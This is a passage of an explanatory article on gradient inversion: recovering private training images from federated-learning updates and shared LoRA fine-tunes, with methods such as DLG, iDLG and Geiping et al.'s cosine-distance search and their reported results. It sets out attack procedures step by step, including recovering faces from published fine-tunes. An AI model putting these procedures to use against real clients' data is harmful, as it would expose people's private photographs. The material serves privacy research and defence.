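# Reconstructing training data from model updates by gradient matching, from image classifiers to fine-tuned diffusion models

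## Model updates and what an attacker sees of them

Gradient matching, often called gradient inversion, reconstructs private training data from the changes that the data make to a neural network. People and companies who train networks often keep their data private and share only these changes, called model updates. An attacker who obtains an update can make up some data, compute the update they would have produced, and adjust the data until the two updates match. Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020), in *Inverting Gradients*, made it work on deep image classifiers. Other researchers have since tried it on language models and image generators, with very uneven results.

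### Loss, gradient and update

A network's behaviour depends on its weights, a long list of numbers written θ. For a training image x with label y, the loss L(θ; x, y) measures how far the network's output is from the right answer. The gradient g = ∇L(θ; x, y) holds one slope per weight: it tells how much the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. Training moves every weight a small step the other way,

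θ_new = θ − τ g,

where τ is the learning rate. After l such steps the total change is

Δθ = θ_after − θ_before = −τ (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₗ),

and each gradient in the sum belongs to slightly different weights, because the previous step has already moved them. Both g and Δθ count as model updates. After a single step they carry the same information, since anyone who knows τ can divide it out. After many steps an observer sees only the sum. The formula also assumes plain gradient descent. Optimisers such as Adam rescale each step using a running record of earlier gradients, and then Δθ is no longer a simple sum.

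A gradient can contain far more numbers than the image it was computed from, which helps the attacker. A small network for recognising handwritten digits can have 199,210 weights, and so as many numbers in its gradient, while the image of the digit has 784 pixels. Geiping and colleagues point out that this does not guarantee the image can be recovered, because the gradient depends on it non-linearly.

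### Two ways an update gets out

The best-known setting is federated learning. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) proposed it for training on the photos and typed messages on people's phones without collecting them in a data centre. In each training round, a server picks some of the participating devices (clients) and sends them the current weights. Each client computes an update on its own data and returns it, and the server combines the updates into new weights for the next round.

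The protocol comes in two forms. In federated SGD (FedSGD, after stochastic gradient descent), client k computes the average gradient gₖ over its nₖ local examples and sends that. With n examples across all clients, the server applies

θ_new = θ − τ Σₖ (nₖ/n) gₖ.

In federated averaging (FedAvg), each client takes several training steps and sends back the resulting weights, which the server averages in the same proportions. A client that goes through its data E times in batches of size B takes E·nₖ/B steps, so five passes through 600 examples in batches of 10 make 300 steps. One pass with all the data in a single batch gives FedSGD again. McMahan and colleagues introduced the extra local steps to save bandwidth, not for privacy, and needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds. The extra steps also change what the server sees. It subtracts the weights it sent out from the weights that come back and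 gets Δθ, where FedSGD would have given it g. NIST, the US standards institute, notes that in plain FedAvg the server receives every client's update individually.

The original privacy argument started from a theorem that an update cannot contain more information than the data behind it. It added the expectation, which gradient matching tests, that an update will generally contain much less. McMahan and colleagues themselves qualified this expectation in a footnote, noting that if a model's input is a tally of which words occur in a text, the non-zero entries of its gradient reveal exactly which words the user typed. They thought the sum of many gradients from a dense image network was a harder target, though they allowed that attacks were still possible.

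An attacker can also obtain an update from published weights. Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing model on a small dataset of one's own, and many people upload the result. If the base model is also public, anyone can compute Δθ for the entire fine-tuning run as the difference between the two sets of weights. *Risks When Sharing LoRA Fine-Tuned Diffusion Model Weights* (Yao, 2024) studies the case of a user who adapts an image generator to a few photographs of a face and posts the weights on a public hub so that friends can use them. *LoRAShield* (2025) mentions millions of shared fine-tunes of this kind and names Civitai as one platform that hosts them.

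### What the attacker may do and know

Most of the research assumes an honest-but-curious server. Geiping and colleagues define this as a server that may store each user's update and analyse it separately, but follows the training protocol. It does not redesign the network to suit the attack, and it sends out the actual weights of the model it is training.

A malicious server drops these restraints, and the problem becomes much easier. It could put a fully connected layer at the front of the network and compute that layer's input from its gradient by simple division. More subtly, it could swap two rows in the final layer, so that the network treats a correct label as a mistake and produces a larger, more informative gradient. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, judge that clients can easily detect tampering with the model, whereas Geiping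 and colleagues thought the row swap hard to notice.

Someone who downloads published weights cannot tamper with training, because it is already over. This attacker is in the same position as an honest-but-curious server that sees only one large update.

The attacker's other knowledge matters at least as much as the update. Geiping and colleagues assume the attacker knows the label, because it can be recovered from the gradient of a classifier's last layer, and the number of local steps, because a small number can be found by trial and error. Yao assumes that the base weights, the network's structure and the fine-tuning algorithm are public, and that the photographs and their captions are secret.

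### How a diffusion model learns

The gradient of a classifier depends on an image and a label. With a diffusion model, the kind of image generator behind Stable Diffusion, two random draws come into it as well. These models produce pictures by starting from pure noise and removing it bit by bit, and they learn to do so by practising on real images with artificial noise. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, gave the training procedure its standard form. For each step the trainer takes an image x, draws a timestep t at random between 1 and T (they used T = 1,000), draws random noise ε of the same size as the image, and mixes the two:

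xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε.

The number ᾱₜ comes from a fixed schedule and falls from almost 1 at the first timestep to almost 0 at the last. The network, written ε_θ, receives the noisy image and the timestep and has to predict the noise. The loss is its squared error:

L = ‖ε − ε_θ(xₜ, t)‖².

With the schedule that Ho and colleagues chose, the factor in front of x is about 0.006 at t = 1,000, so the mixture contains almost nothing of the picture and the gradient can depend only weakly on it. At a low timestep, the picture is nearly intact. An observer cannot tell directly which case applies, because the trainer uses t and ε for one step and does not send them with the update. Anyone who wants to match such a gradient has to know these values or search for them too.

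Stable Diffusion adds two components from *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). To save computation, an encoder compresses the image into a smaller array z, the latent, and all the noising and denoising happens on that latent. A decoder then turns the finished latent back into a picture. A second encoder turns a text prompt into numbers c that steer the denoising. The loss becomes ‖ε − ε_θ(zₜ, t, c)‖², so the caption of a training image also affects the gradient.

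### LoRA and DreamBooth

Few hobbyists retrain all the weights of a large model. They mostly use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, developed for language models. LoRA leaves a weight matrix W of size d × k as it is and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes with

W + BA,

where B is d × r, A is r × k, and the rank r is small. (A constant factor also multiplies BA.) Training changes only A and B. For a 768 × 768 matrix and rank 16, that means 24,576 numbers in place of 589,824. In the case of the language model GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the file that each new task requires from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

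At the start, A is random and B is zero, so their product BA is zero and fine-tuning begins exactly at the base model. An attacker with a published LoRA file therefore doesn't need to subtract the base weights, because BA is already the change to W.

Training A and B instead of the full matrix also limits what an attacker sees. If G is the gradient that the full matrix would have received, B receives only GAᵀ and A receives only BᵀG, each a projection of G onto r dimensions. In the first step A receives no gradient, since B is still zero. The file holds the final A, so a stranger who downloads it does not know the random A from which training started. A federated server does know it if it sent out the starting matrices.

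*DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) specifies what to train on to teach a text-to-image model one particular subject, such as somebody's dog or face. The training set includes three to five pictures of the subject, all captioned "a [identifier] [class noun]". The class noun is a word like "dog", and the identifier is a rare string with almost no meaning to the model before training. Yao and many users call the identifier a trigger word. After about a thousand training steps, which took five minutes on one graphics processor, prompts with the trigger word produce the subject in new poses and places.

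Training on so few pictures can make the model lose its ability to generate other dogs. To reduce this risk, DreamBooth uses class images, which are up to about a thousand pictures that the base model generates from the plain prompt "a dog" before fine-tuning. A second term in the training loss penalizes errors in denoising these pictures. Part of the resulting update therefore comes from the private photographs and part from synthetic pictures that the attacker has never seen.

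The trigger word has to stay secret, since anybody who learns it can ask the model for the face. Prompting a model to repeat memorised images is a separate attack that uses the model's outputs, and Yao objects that its best-known demonstration assumed knowledge of the training captions. Membership inference is another separate attack, which Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) define in *SoK* as trying to find out whether a record the attacker already holds was in the training set.

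### Judging a reconstruction

Researchers score reconstructed images with a handful of standard measures.

| Measure | What it compares | Better reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| PSNR | Pixel values, as mean squared error on a decibel scale | Higher |
| SSIM | Brightness, contrast and structure in small patches | Higher (1 means identical) |
| LPIPS | Features that a trained vision network extracts from both images | Lower |
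| CLIP-I | Embeddings from CLIP, a network trained to match images with text | Higher |
| Recognition accuracy | Share of reconstructions that a face recogniser assigns to the right person | Higher |

For pixels between 0 and 1, PSNR equals −10 log₁₀ of the mean squared error. At 20 decibels the typical pixel is off by a tenth of the full range, and at 10 decibels by almost a third. All of these scores require the true images or the true identity. *FedPix* (2026) notes that researchers can use PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS for evaluation, but a real server could not compute them.

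Measures such as SSIM and LPIPS may not track privacy well. In *Privacy Assessment on Reconstructed Images*, Sun, Gazagnadou and colleagues (2023) had people judge whether they could recognise the content of reconstructed pictures. They then ranked 14 classifiers by how much each one leaked, once according to these judgements and once according to each measure. Kendall's rank correlation with the human ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, was 0.29 for SSIM and 0.40 for LPIPS. Fourteen models from one dataset are a small sample, but the agreement is poor enough to make a difference of a decibel or two hard to interpret. An image classifier used in place of the human judges reached 0.70 in a preliminary test, which supports using measures based on what a picture shows.

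CLIP-I is such a measure, but Ruiz and colleagues warn that it was not built to separate subjects that fit the same description, such as two different yellow clocks. In their data, real photographs of the same subject averaged 0.885, not 1. Two strangers photographed from the front also fit much the same description, so a fairly high CLIP-I is weak evidence that an attack found the right person, which recognition accuracy tests directly.

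The choice of measure depends on whether leakage means recovering the exact pixels of a training image, which PSNR and SSIM are meant to measure, or recovering a person's identity. Yao argues that privacy is already lost when a reconstruction shows the same person, whatever the pose or background. A sharp new portrait of the right person may score badly on every pixel measure, while a reconstruction that gets the wall and the jacket right but smears the face may score well. The early work on classifiers mostly reports pixel measures. In Yao's experiments with Stable Diffusion, the attack succeeds if the face belongs to the right person, even if no such photograph was ever in the training set.

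## Recovering one image from one gradient (Geiping et al. 2020)

Reconstruction is easiest when the update is the gradient of a single image. Geiping and colleagues used this case to find out how good a reconstruction can get, then turned to the longer updates of federated averaging. They built on earlier work that had recovered inputs from much simpler networks.

### Attacks before 2020

Phong, Aono and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning via Additively Homomorphic Encryption*, re-examined a 2015 system by Shokri and Shmatikov in which several parties train a network together without showing each other their data. They pointed out that the server could learn something about the data even if it followed the protocol. Geiping and colleagues credit them with proving that anyone can compute the input of a single neuron or a single linear layer from its gradient. Phong and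 colleagues proposed closing this leak by encrypting the gradients so that the server could still add them up.

Deep image networks do not allow such a direct calculation, so Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, replaced it with a search. Their method, known as DLG, starts from a random dummy input x′ and a random dummy label y′ and computes the gradient that the two produce. It then adjusts both to reduce the squared distance to the observed gradient g:

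min ‖∇L(θ; x′, y′) − g‖².

The optimiser is L-BFGS, which uses the slopes from earlier steps to estimate how the slope is changing and decide how far to go next. Within 1,200 iterations, DLG recovered handwritten digits, house numbers, small photographs and faces almost exactly. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the mean squared error stayed below 0.03 on all four datasets, while an earlier method using an image generator had errors above 0.2. Digits on a clean background were the easiest to recover, and faces took more iterations.

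The networks in these experiments suited the attack unusually well. DLG needs a network whose slopes change smoothly, but most image networks use ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone, so its slope jumps at zero. Zhu and colleagues replaced it with the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve. They also removed strides, which make convolutional layers skip positions and shrink the picture. All their experiments used random weights, although they argued that the attack could happen at any time during training. Geiping and colleagues object that such choices make reconstruction easier and that an honest-but-curious server cannot make them.

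DLG also got the label wrong fairly often. Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (2020), in *iDLG*, found that an attacker does not need to guess it. A classifier's last layer produces one score per class, and the network converts the scores into probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on. The usual loss, called cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability for the correct class. Its derivative with respect to the score of class i is

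pᵢ − 1 if i is the correct class, and pᵢ otherwise.

Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so this derivative is negative for the correct class and positive for all others. If a network gives three classes the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the second class is correct, the derivatives are 0.7, −0.8 and 0.1. In the gradient of the last weight matrix, the row for each class equals its derivative times the layer's input. After a ReLU the input has no negative entries, so only the correct class's row has negative numbers.

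Zhao and colleagues ran their method and DLG 1,000 times on each of three datasets. Their method found the right label every time, while DLG found it 89.9% of the time on handwritten digits, 83.3% on small photographs with 100 classes, and 79.1% on faces with 5,749 identities. Knowing the label also speeds up the search for the image. In one example with a face, their method took 90 iterations to reach about the same quality as DLG did in 200. The method works only if the attacker has a separate gradient for each training example.

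### The exact input of a fully connected layer

In a fully connected layer, every output depends on every input. The layer receives a vector x and computes

y = Ax + b,

where A is a matrix of weights and b, the bias, holds one constant per output. Geiping and colleagues prove that an attacker can compute x exactly from the layer's gradient, wherever in the network the layer sits. They generalised an example by Phong's group.

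The proof is short. Write δᵢ for the derivative of the loss with respect to output yᵢ. If bᵢ rises a little, yᵢ rises by the same amount, so the gradient for the bias is

∂L/∂bᵢ = δᵢ.

If the weight Aᵢⱼ rises a little, yᵢ rises by xⱼ times that amount. The gradient for the whole row of weights is therefore

∂L/∂Aᵢ = δᵢ · x.

Both gradients are part of the update. Dividing the row by the bias gradient cancels δᵢ and leaves x.

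Take a layer with three inputs, x = (0.2, 0.5, 0.9), and an output for which δ = −0.4. The client computes the weight-gradient row

−0.4 · (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) = (−0.08, −0.20, −0.36)

and the bias gradient −0.4. The attacker sees only these four numbers. Dividing each entry of the row by −0.4 gives 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, which is the input. The attacker needed no search, no guess about what images look like, and no knowledge of the label.

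The division requires at least one output with a non-zero bias gradient. If ReLU has set an output to zero, its row and its bias gradient are both zero, but the attacker can pick another row. *Dropout is NOT All You Need to Prevent Gradient Leakage* (Scheliga, Mäder and Seeland, 2022) points out that removing the biases from a model easily mitigates such attacks. However, this protects a single image only weakly, because each row is still a multiple of x and so shows the picture up to an unknown brightness factor.

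If all the earlier layers are also fully connected, the attacker can work back to the image layer by layer. The known weights and the δ values give Aᵀδ, the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's input, which is also the previous layer's output. The attacker can use this derivative in place of the bias gradient to repeat the division at the previous layer, even if that layer has no bias.

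Bouros and Liavas (2026), in *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*, show that when a batch contains several images, the division returns a weighted mixture of them instead of one exact image, with weights that add up to 1. If a second image (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) with δ = −0.1 is added to the example, the summed row is (−0.14, −0.21, −0.39) and the summed bias gradient is −0.5. The quotient is (0.28, 0.42, 0.78), which is 80% of the first image plus 20% of the second. Other outputs of the layer give other mixtures. The attacker still learns a good deal but has to separate the images.

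Most image classifiers begin with convolutional layers. These apply the same small filter at every position in the picture, so the gradient of each filter weight sums contributions from all positions, and a simple division can't separate them. The exact result then applies only to the fully connected layer at the end, whose input is a list of features extracted by the earlier layers. Reviewers for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, were unimpressed by the theorem for this reason. One wrote that networks made only of fully connected layers are very rare in practice, and that the paper gave no evidence that the features expose anything critical. To recover the picture from a convolutional network's gradient, the attacker has to search for it.

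### The search step by step

The attacker starts with the observed gradient g*, the network and its weights, and the label y. According to the instructions for Geiping and colleagues' published code, the program also needs the image size and the mean and standard deviation of the dataset's pixels. For any dummy input x, write g(x) = ∇L(θ; x, y) for the gradient it would produce. The attack looks for the image that minimises

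1 − ⟨g(x), g*⟩ / (‖g(x)‖ ‖g*‖) + α · TV(x), with every pixel between 0 and 1.

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. One minus the fraction is the cosine distance, which is 0 when the gradients point the same way and 1 when they are perpendicular. TV(x) is the total variation, the summed difference between neighbouring pixels, which is large for noisy images and small for smooth ones. The number α sets how much smoothness counts, and Geiping and colleagues use 0.01 unless they state otherwise.

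The search runs as follows.

1. Fill the dummy input with random values from a normal distribution.
2. Feed it to the network, compare the output with the label, and compute the dummy gradient g(x) just as a client would.
3. Compute the cosine distance to g* and add the smoothness penalty.
4. Work out for every pixel whether raising it would increase or reduce this total. The weights stay fixed throughout.
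5. Keep only the signs of these slopes and pass them to the optimiser Adam, which moves the pixels.
6. Push any pixel that has left the permitted range back to its edge.
7. Return to step 2, up to 24,000 times. The step size falls to a tenth after three eighths of the iterations, and again after five eighths and seven eighths.

Step 4 is the unusual part. A pixel affects the total mainly through the dummy gradient, so the attacker has to differentiate something that is already a derivative. By the chain rule, the slope of the distance D with respect to the pixels is

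∇ₓD = Jᵀ ∇_g D, where J = ∂g/∂x = ∂²L/∂θ∂x.

The matrix J has one row per weight and one column per pixel. For the small digit recogniser mentioned earlier, J would have about 156 million entries. Automatic differentiation software computes the product without constructing J, in roughly the way it computes ordinary gradients, which makes the attack computationally feasible.

These second derivatives are also why Geiping and colleagues replaced L-BFGS with Adam. In a ReLU network, they jump whenever a unit switches on or off. L-BFGS estimates how they change from one step to the next, which amounts to approximating third derivatives, and the jumps make this estimate unreliable. Adam makes no such estimate. Geiping and colleagues took the idea of using signs from research on adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that make a classifier fail. Adam averages the signs over many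 iterations, so step sizes still differ between pixels and the image can settle on exact values.

A single run can get stuck, so the attacker can start again from different noise and keep the result with the lowest final total, which requires no knowledge of the true image. Geiping and colleagues found that restarts help moderately, but mostly left them out of their measurements to save computing time. The example command in their code uses 32 restarts.

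### Why match only the direction

The cosine distance between two gradients depends on their directions but not their lengths. If the observed gradient is (3, 4) and a dummy input produces (0.3, 0.4), the squared distance is 20.25 but the cosine distance is zero. When both gradients have length 1, the squared distance is twice the cosine distance.

Geiping and colleagues argue that the gradient's length mainly reflects how well the network already handles the image. A network that classifies a picture confidently and correctly produces a short gradient because its weights need little correction. Its direction describes how the weights should change relative to one another, and so how the network's predictions on other inputs would shift. The direction depends much more on what is in the picture. The argument holds exactly for the fully connected layer. If the four numbers in the example were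 all ten times larger, the division would still return (0.2, 0.5, 0.9).

For deep networks, the claim that a good match doesn't need the gradient's length was mostly intuition. One reviewer of Geiping and colleagues' paper asked whether they had a justification or just a feeling, and suggested an experiment to explore it. *TS-Inverse* (2025), which studies models that forecast time series such as energy use, argues that the length is essential, and reports better reconstructions from the sum of absolute differences than from the cosine distance.

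Balunović, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Framework for Gradient Leakage*, make sense of such disagreements by asking what an ideal attacker would do. Roughly, this attacker looks for the image x with the highest value of

log p(g | x) + log p(x),

where the first term measures how likely the observed gradient is if x is the true image, and the second how plausible x is as an image at all. If the client has added Gaussian noise to the gradient, the first term turns into the squared distance. If every image is equally plausible, the second term drops out, and the result is DLG. The 2020 attack corresponds to a different assumption about the noise and to a preference for smooth images. On this account no distance is best in general, because the right choice depends on what has happened to the gradient on its way to the attacker.

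When the attacker has the exact gradient, there is no noise to model. The true image brings both the squared distance and the cosine distance to zero, so the choice between them only affects how easily the search reaches zero. Which one makes the search easier has to be tested by experiment, and the result can differ between image classifiers and forecasting models.

Later work still uses Geiping et al.'s combination of cosine distance and total variation. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) use it as their base attack in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, although they think early demonstrations made such attacks look more widely effective than they are. Bouros and Liavas also use it, and add penalties that keep the dummy inputs close to the mixtures they calculate from the fully connected layers.

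### Results on small images

Geiping and colleagues compared their method with the older combination of squared distance and L-BFGS on the first 100 validation images of CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes. They attacked two networks, each both with random weights and after training. One was the shallow, smooth network from the DLG experiments, which they call LeNet. The other was a ResNet, a deeper and much more common type with ReLU and shortcuts between layers. The table gives the mean PSNR in decibels.

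| Method | LeNet, untrained | LeNet, trained | ResNet, untrained | ResNet, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance, L-BFGS | 46.25 | 13.24 | 10.29 | 6.90 |
| Cosine distance, Adam | 18.00 | 18.08 | 19.83 | 13.95 |

On the untrained LeNet, the old method does far better, at 46 decibels against 18 for the new attack. The typical pixel is off by half a percent of the full range with the old method and by about an eighth with the new one. This is probably because the untrained LeNet is smooth, which suits the old method's optimizer, L-BFGS, so it can converge to an almost exact solution. Even so, the old method's results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 12.66 decibels.

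Training the same LeNet, with nothing else changed, lowers the old method's score by 33 decibels. On the trained ResNet, the old method recovers nothing. Its average there is 6.90 decibels, and a plain mid-grey square scores at least 6.02 against any picture, because no pixel can be off by more than half the range. The old method did this poorly even though Geiping and colleagues gave it 16 restarts on the LeNet and 8 on the ResNet. They gave their own method a single run, which finished sooner.

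The new method's score on the trained ResNet, 13.95 decibels, also looks poor, since the typical pixel is off by a fifth of the range of pixel values. But Geiping and colleagues describe the images as recognisable and think they look better than those from the untrained ResNet, which score almost six decibels higher.

Geiping and colleagues changed one component at a time to find out which change mattered. They used a trained 18-layer ResNet (ResNet-18) and averaged the results over ten images.

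| Version of the attack | PSNR (decibels) |
|---|---|
| Complete | 20.12 |
| Without total variation | 19.96 |
| Squared distance in place of cosine distance | 15.13 |
| L-BFGS in place of Adam | 5.13 |

The optimiser made the largest difference to the 2020 attack. With L-BFGS, the result is worse than the grey square. The cosine distance adds five decibels, well outside the standard errors of about one decibel or less, which gives the reviewer part of the justification they asked for. Total variation adds 0.16 decibels, too little to distinguish from chance with ten images, and Geiping and colleagues call the effect of the signs minor. One of the reviewers complained that swapping the distance and the optimiser for other common ones was too small a contribution, but on this network those two changes make the difference between noise and a recognisable picture.

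### Large photographs and the effect of the network

Geiping and colleagues got their most striking results on ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs. They attacked a trained ResNet-152, which has 152 layers, and used every thousandth picture from the validation set to avoid choosing favourable cases. They had no earlier results at this size to compare with, and they judged the reconstructions by eye, without reporting a score or success rate.

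The amount of leakage varied greatly from image to image. Two photographs of tench, a kind of fish, came out very clearly, while almost nothing usable was recovered from a photograph of a black swan. With a smaller trained network, a German shepherd came out very well, and a giant panda came out well but in the wrong place. The lettering on an ambulance was unreadable, and the petals of a flower could not be counted. A reviewer called the attack "inconsistent at best", but added that this was enough to show that gradients are not private. That seems fair, since a client has no obvious way to know in advance how much of its picture an attacker could recover.

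Training the network makes reconstruction harder. If a network fits two different pictures perfectly, both produce a gradient of zero and no attacker can tell them apart. Real networks rarely fit that well, and Geiping and colleagues found that the gradients of trained networks, though much smaller, still had usable directions. They acknowledge in an appendix that very small gradients may contain less information. A gradient's magnitude may therefore affect how much it reveals about a picture, even though the attack compares only gradient directions.

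Reconstructions from trained networks can also contain details that are not in the original. One reconstructed capercaillie, a large grouse, had bluer feathers than in the photograph, and a reconstructed owl had conspicuously large eyes. Geiping and colleagues attribute this to features the network learned as typical of the class. An attacker without the original cannot tell which details come from the private picture and which from the network's other training data.

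The reconstructions often lose objects' positions too. Most objects had moved, and a snake and a gecko appeared twice. Geiping and colleagues attribute this to data augmentation, which means training on shifted or otherwise altered copies of each picture. This makes the network less sensitive to where an object is.

Padding matters for a similar reason. Convolutional networks usually surround each picture with zeros so that the filters can reach the edges, and these zeros carry information about position. Geiping and colleagues also tried a network with circular padding, where the left edge continues at the right edge and the top at the bottom. Shifting the picture does not change this network's output. The attack recovered a fairly good picture from the zero-padded network, but from the circular one it recovered an object broken into pieces, with no way to tell its original position.

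Wider networks leaked more about the image. When Geiping and colleagues raised the number of channels in a ResNet-18 from 16 to 128, the PSNR of the reconstruction rose from 19 to almost 23 decibels, probably because a wider network gives the attacker more gradient values to match. Results also varied more between runs, so the attacker needs more restarts. Depth made little difference in their tests, although Guo and colleagues later found that more complicated networks, higher resolution and better training all weaken the attack.

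### What the attacker had to know

These results rest on a number of conditions.

- The attacker knows the weights at the moment of the training step, the architecture and the loss function. A federated server has all three.
- The attacker knows the label. For a single image the method from *iDLG* supplies it.
- The batch is small, ideally one image, and the attacker knows how many images it contains.
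- The client sends the update as it is, without adding noise, clipping it or encrypting it.
- The attacker can repeat the client's computation exactly, so that the true image really would produce the observed gradient.

*On Gradient Leakage in Federated Learning* (Du, Hu et al.) ranks attackers' assumptions by how easily a real server could meet them, from level 0 (easiest) to level 5 (hardest). Knowing the gradient, the model, the image size and the number of images is level 0, using a smoothness penalty such as total variation is level 1, and assuming a malicious server is level 5. On this scale, the attack as the 2020 paper describes it makes modest assumptions.

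In *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021) found that the published code also relies on a hidden assumption about batch normalisation. Many image networks contain layers that rescale their inputs to a standard mean and variance. During training, each of these layers uses the mean and variance of the current batch, which depend on the private images. The code assumes that the attacker receives these means and variances along with the gradient. Clients don't need to send them, and Du and colleagues place them at level 4.

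Huang and colleagues then tested the attack without access to the batch statistics. Reconstructions were poor when the attacker replaced them with long-run averages over the whole training set. A better attack estimated the batch statistics from the dummy input while optimising it, using the long-run averages as a guide. This recovered much of a batch of 16 small images, with some details missing, but a single ImageNet picture was no longer recognisable. So for networks with batch normalisation, reconstructing the large photographs depended on information that a careful client would not share. This objection does not apply to networks that have no batch normalisation layers or that normalise with fixed statistics.

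The attacker must repeat the client's computation exactly, which dropout makes difficult. Dropout is a common training technique that switches off a random selection of units at every step, so that the network does not come to depend on any one of them. Without dropout, an ordinary classifier always gives the same gradient for the same image, label and weights. With dropout, the gradient also depends on which units were switched off, and the client does not send this selection, known as the dropout mask, with the update. An attacker who draws new random masks in every iteration gets a different gradient each time, while leaving dropout off gives a stable gradient but from a different network than the client's.

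Scheliga and colleagues measured the effect of dropout by running the 2020 attack on a vision transformer, an image network built from the same components as language models. Without dropout, the reconstructions of CIFAR-10 images had an SSIM of 0.87. When dropout turned off a quarter of the units, the SSIM fell to 0.01. Dropout gave less protection to a simpler network made only of fully connected layers, where the SSIM fell from 1.00 to 0.68.

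Scheliga and colleagues then gave the attacker the client's masks and changed nothing else. The SSIM for the vision transformer rose to 0.93, higher than without dropout. The gradient had therefore contained the image, and the attacker had lacked only the random masks needed to interpret it. They also searched for the masks and the image together, and report that this again reconstructs the data with high fidelity. The unknown timestep and noise of a diffusion model pose the same kind of problem.

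## Recovering images from a weight update made of many steps

In federated averaging, a client trains for several steps and returns only its final weights, so the attacker has no single gradient to match. Geiping and colleagues solved this by repeating the client's whole training run on the dummy input.

### Replaying the client's training

Write θ₀ for the weights that the server sends out and θₘ for the client's weights after m steps. For a client that takes l steps on one image x, the update is the familiar sum of gradients:

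Δθ(x) = θₗ − θ₀ = −τ [∇L(θ₀; x, y) + ∇L(θ₁; x, y) + … + ∇L(θₗ₋₁; x, y)].

The client never shares the weights θ₁ to θₗ₋₁. They also depend on x, because a different image would have produced different weights.

The attacker therefore starts at θ₀, takes l training steps on a dummy input x′, and obtains an update Δθ(x′). The search minimises the same objective as before, with Δθ(x′) and Δθ in place of the two gradients. Automatic differentiation works out how each pixel affects the final weights through all l steps. The optimiser then changes the pixels, and the replay starts again from θ₀. (The formula in the 2020 paper evaluates each gradient one step too late. Ghosh and Bhattacharya (2026), in *A Path Integral Surrogate for Multi-Step Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning*, give the correct order.)

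To replay the client's training, the attacker needs to know more than for a single-step update, including the number of steps and the learning rate. The learning rate cancels out of the cosine distance when there is one step, but with several steps it affects the hidden weights between them. If the client used momentum or Adam, the attacker must also reproduce the optimiser's state. If the client trained on more than one image, the replay also has to match which images shared a batch and the order of the batches.

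### An example with one weight

A model with a single weight, w, shows what can go wrong. It multiplies its input x by w, the target is 1, and the loss is ½(wx − 1)², so the gradient with respect to w is x(wx − 1). Training starts at w = 0 with a learning rate of 0.1, and the private input is x = 2.

1. The first gradient is 2 · (0 − 1) = −2, so w rises to 0.2.
2. The second gradient is 2 · (0.4 − 1) = −1.2, so w rises to 0.32.

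The attacker sees that w went from 0 to 0.32. A single number has no direction apart from its sign, so the attacker matches its value. If the attacker assumes that the update was made in one step, they solve 0.1x = 0.32 and infer x = 3.2, which is 60% too large.

An attacker who correctly assumes two steps solves

0.2x − 0.01x³ = 0.32.

This equation has the solutions 2, about 3.12 and about −5.12. An attacker who knows that the input is positive still has two candidates. With x = 3.12, the first step takes w to 0.312 and the second adds 0.008. Both inputs give the same final weight and differ only in the intermediate weight, which the attacker doesn't see. If the client had reported the weight after the first step, the attacker could have computed x = 2 from the value 0.2.

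With l steps the equation has degree 2l − 1, so longer training allows more false solutions. They are less of a problem in real attacks, because a wrong image would have to match a great many weight changes at once. Prior knowledge can also rule out false solutions. An attacker who knows that x cannot exceed 3 is left with the right answer, and limits on pixel values and penalties on noisy images can exclude wrong images in the same way.

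### The 2020 results

Geiping and colleagues tested the replay on CIFAR-10 images and a convolutional network with random weights. With one image and a learning rate of 0.0001, 100 local steps did not make the reconstruction worse. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because 100 steps at that rate move the weights about as far as one step at 0.01, so the 100 gradients were probably much alike.

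They also varied the learning rate over five steps, and the attack failed at 0.1. They point out that training diverges at this rate, so a client would not produce a useful update with it.

Further tests varied the number of images, the batch size and the number of epochs (passes through the client's data). Each score in the table is an average over 100 experiments.

| Images | Batch size | Epochs | Steps | PSNR (decibels) |
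|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 25.05 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 16.92 |
| 8 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 16.49 |
| 8 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 16.58 |
| 8 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 14.66 |

At five steps, reconstruction quality falls by more than eight decibels when the number of images rises from one to eight, and the typical pixel is off by 15% of the full range instead of 6%. With all eight images in a single batch, increasing the number of epochs from one to five makes no difference. Splitting them into batches of two lowers quality by almost two decibels, so how the client divides its data seems to matter more than how often it goes through it.

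These tests favoured the attacker in two ways. The network was untrained, although in federated learning the server mostly handles partly trained ones. Geiping and colleagues also used batches in which no two images had the same label, because otherwise the attacker could not have told which reconstruction belonged to which image.

Their best-known result with many images comes from a different test, in which they attacked the average gradient of 100 CIFAR-100 images. The client took only a single step, so there was no training to replay. Most of the reconstructions were unrecognisable, but the five best still showed what was in the picture. Which images came out well depended partly on the attack's random starting point.

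### Clients that shuffle their data

A real client usually shuffles its images before each epoch and does not report the order. With 50 images in batches of five, ten epochs make 100 steps, and every epoch groups the images differently. *Data Leakage in Federated Averaging* (Dimitrov, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) presents an attack designed for this case.

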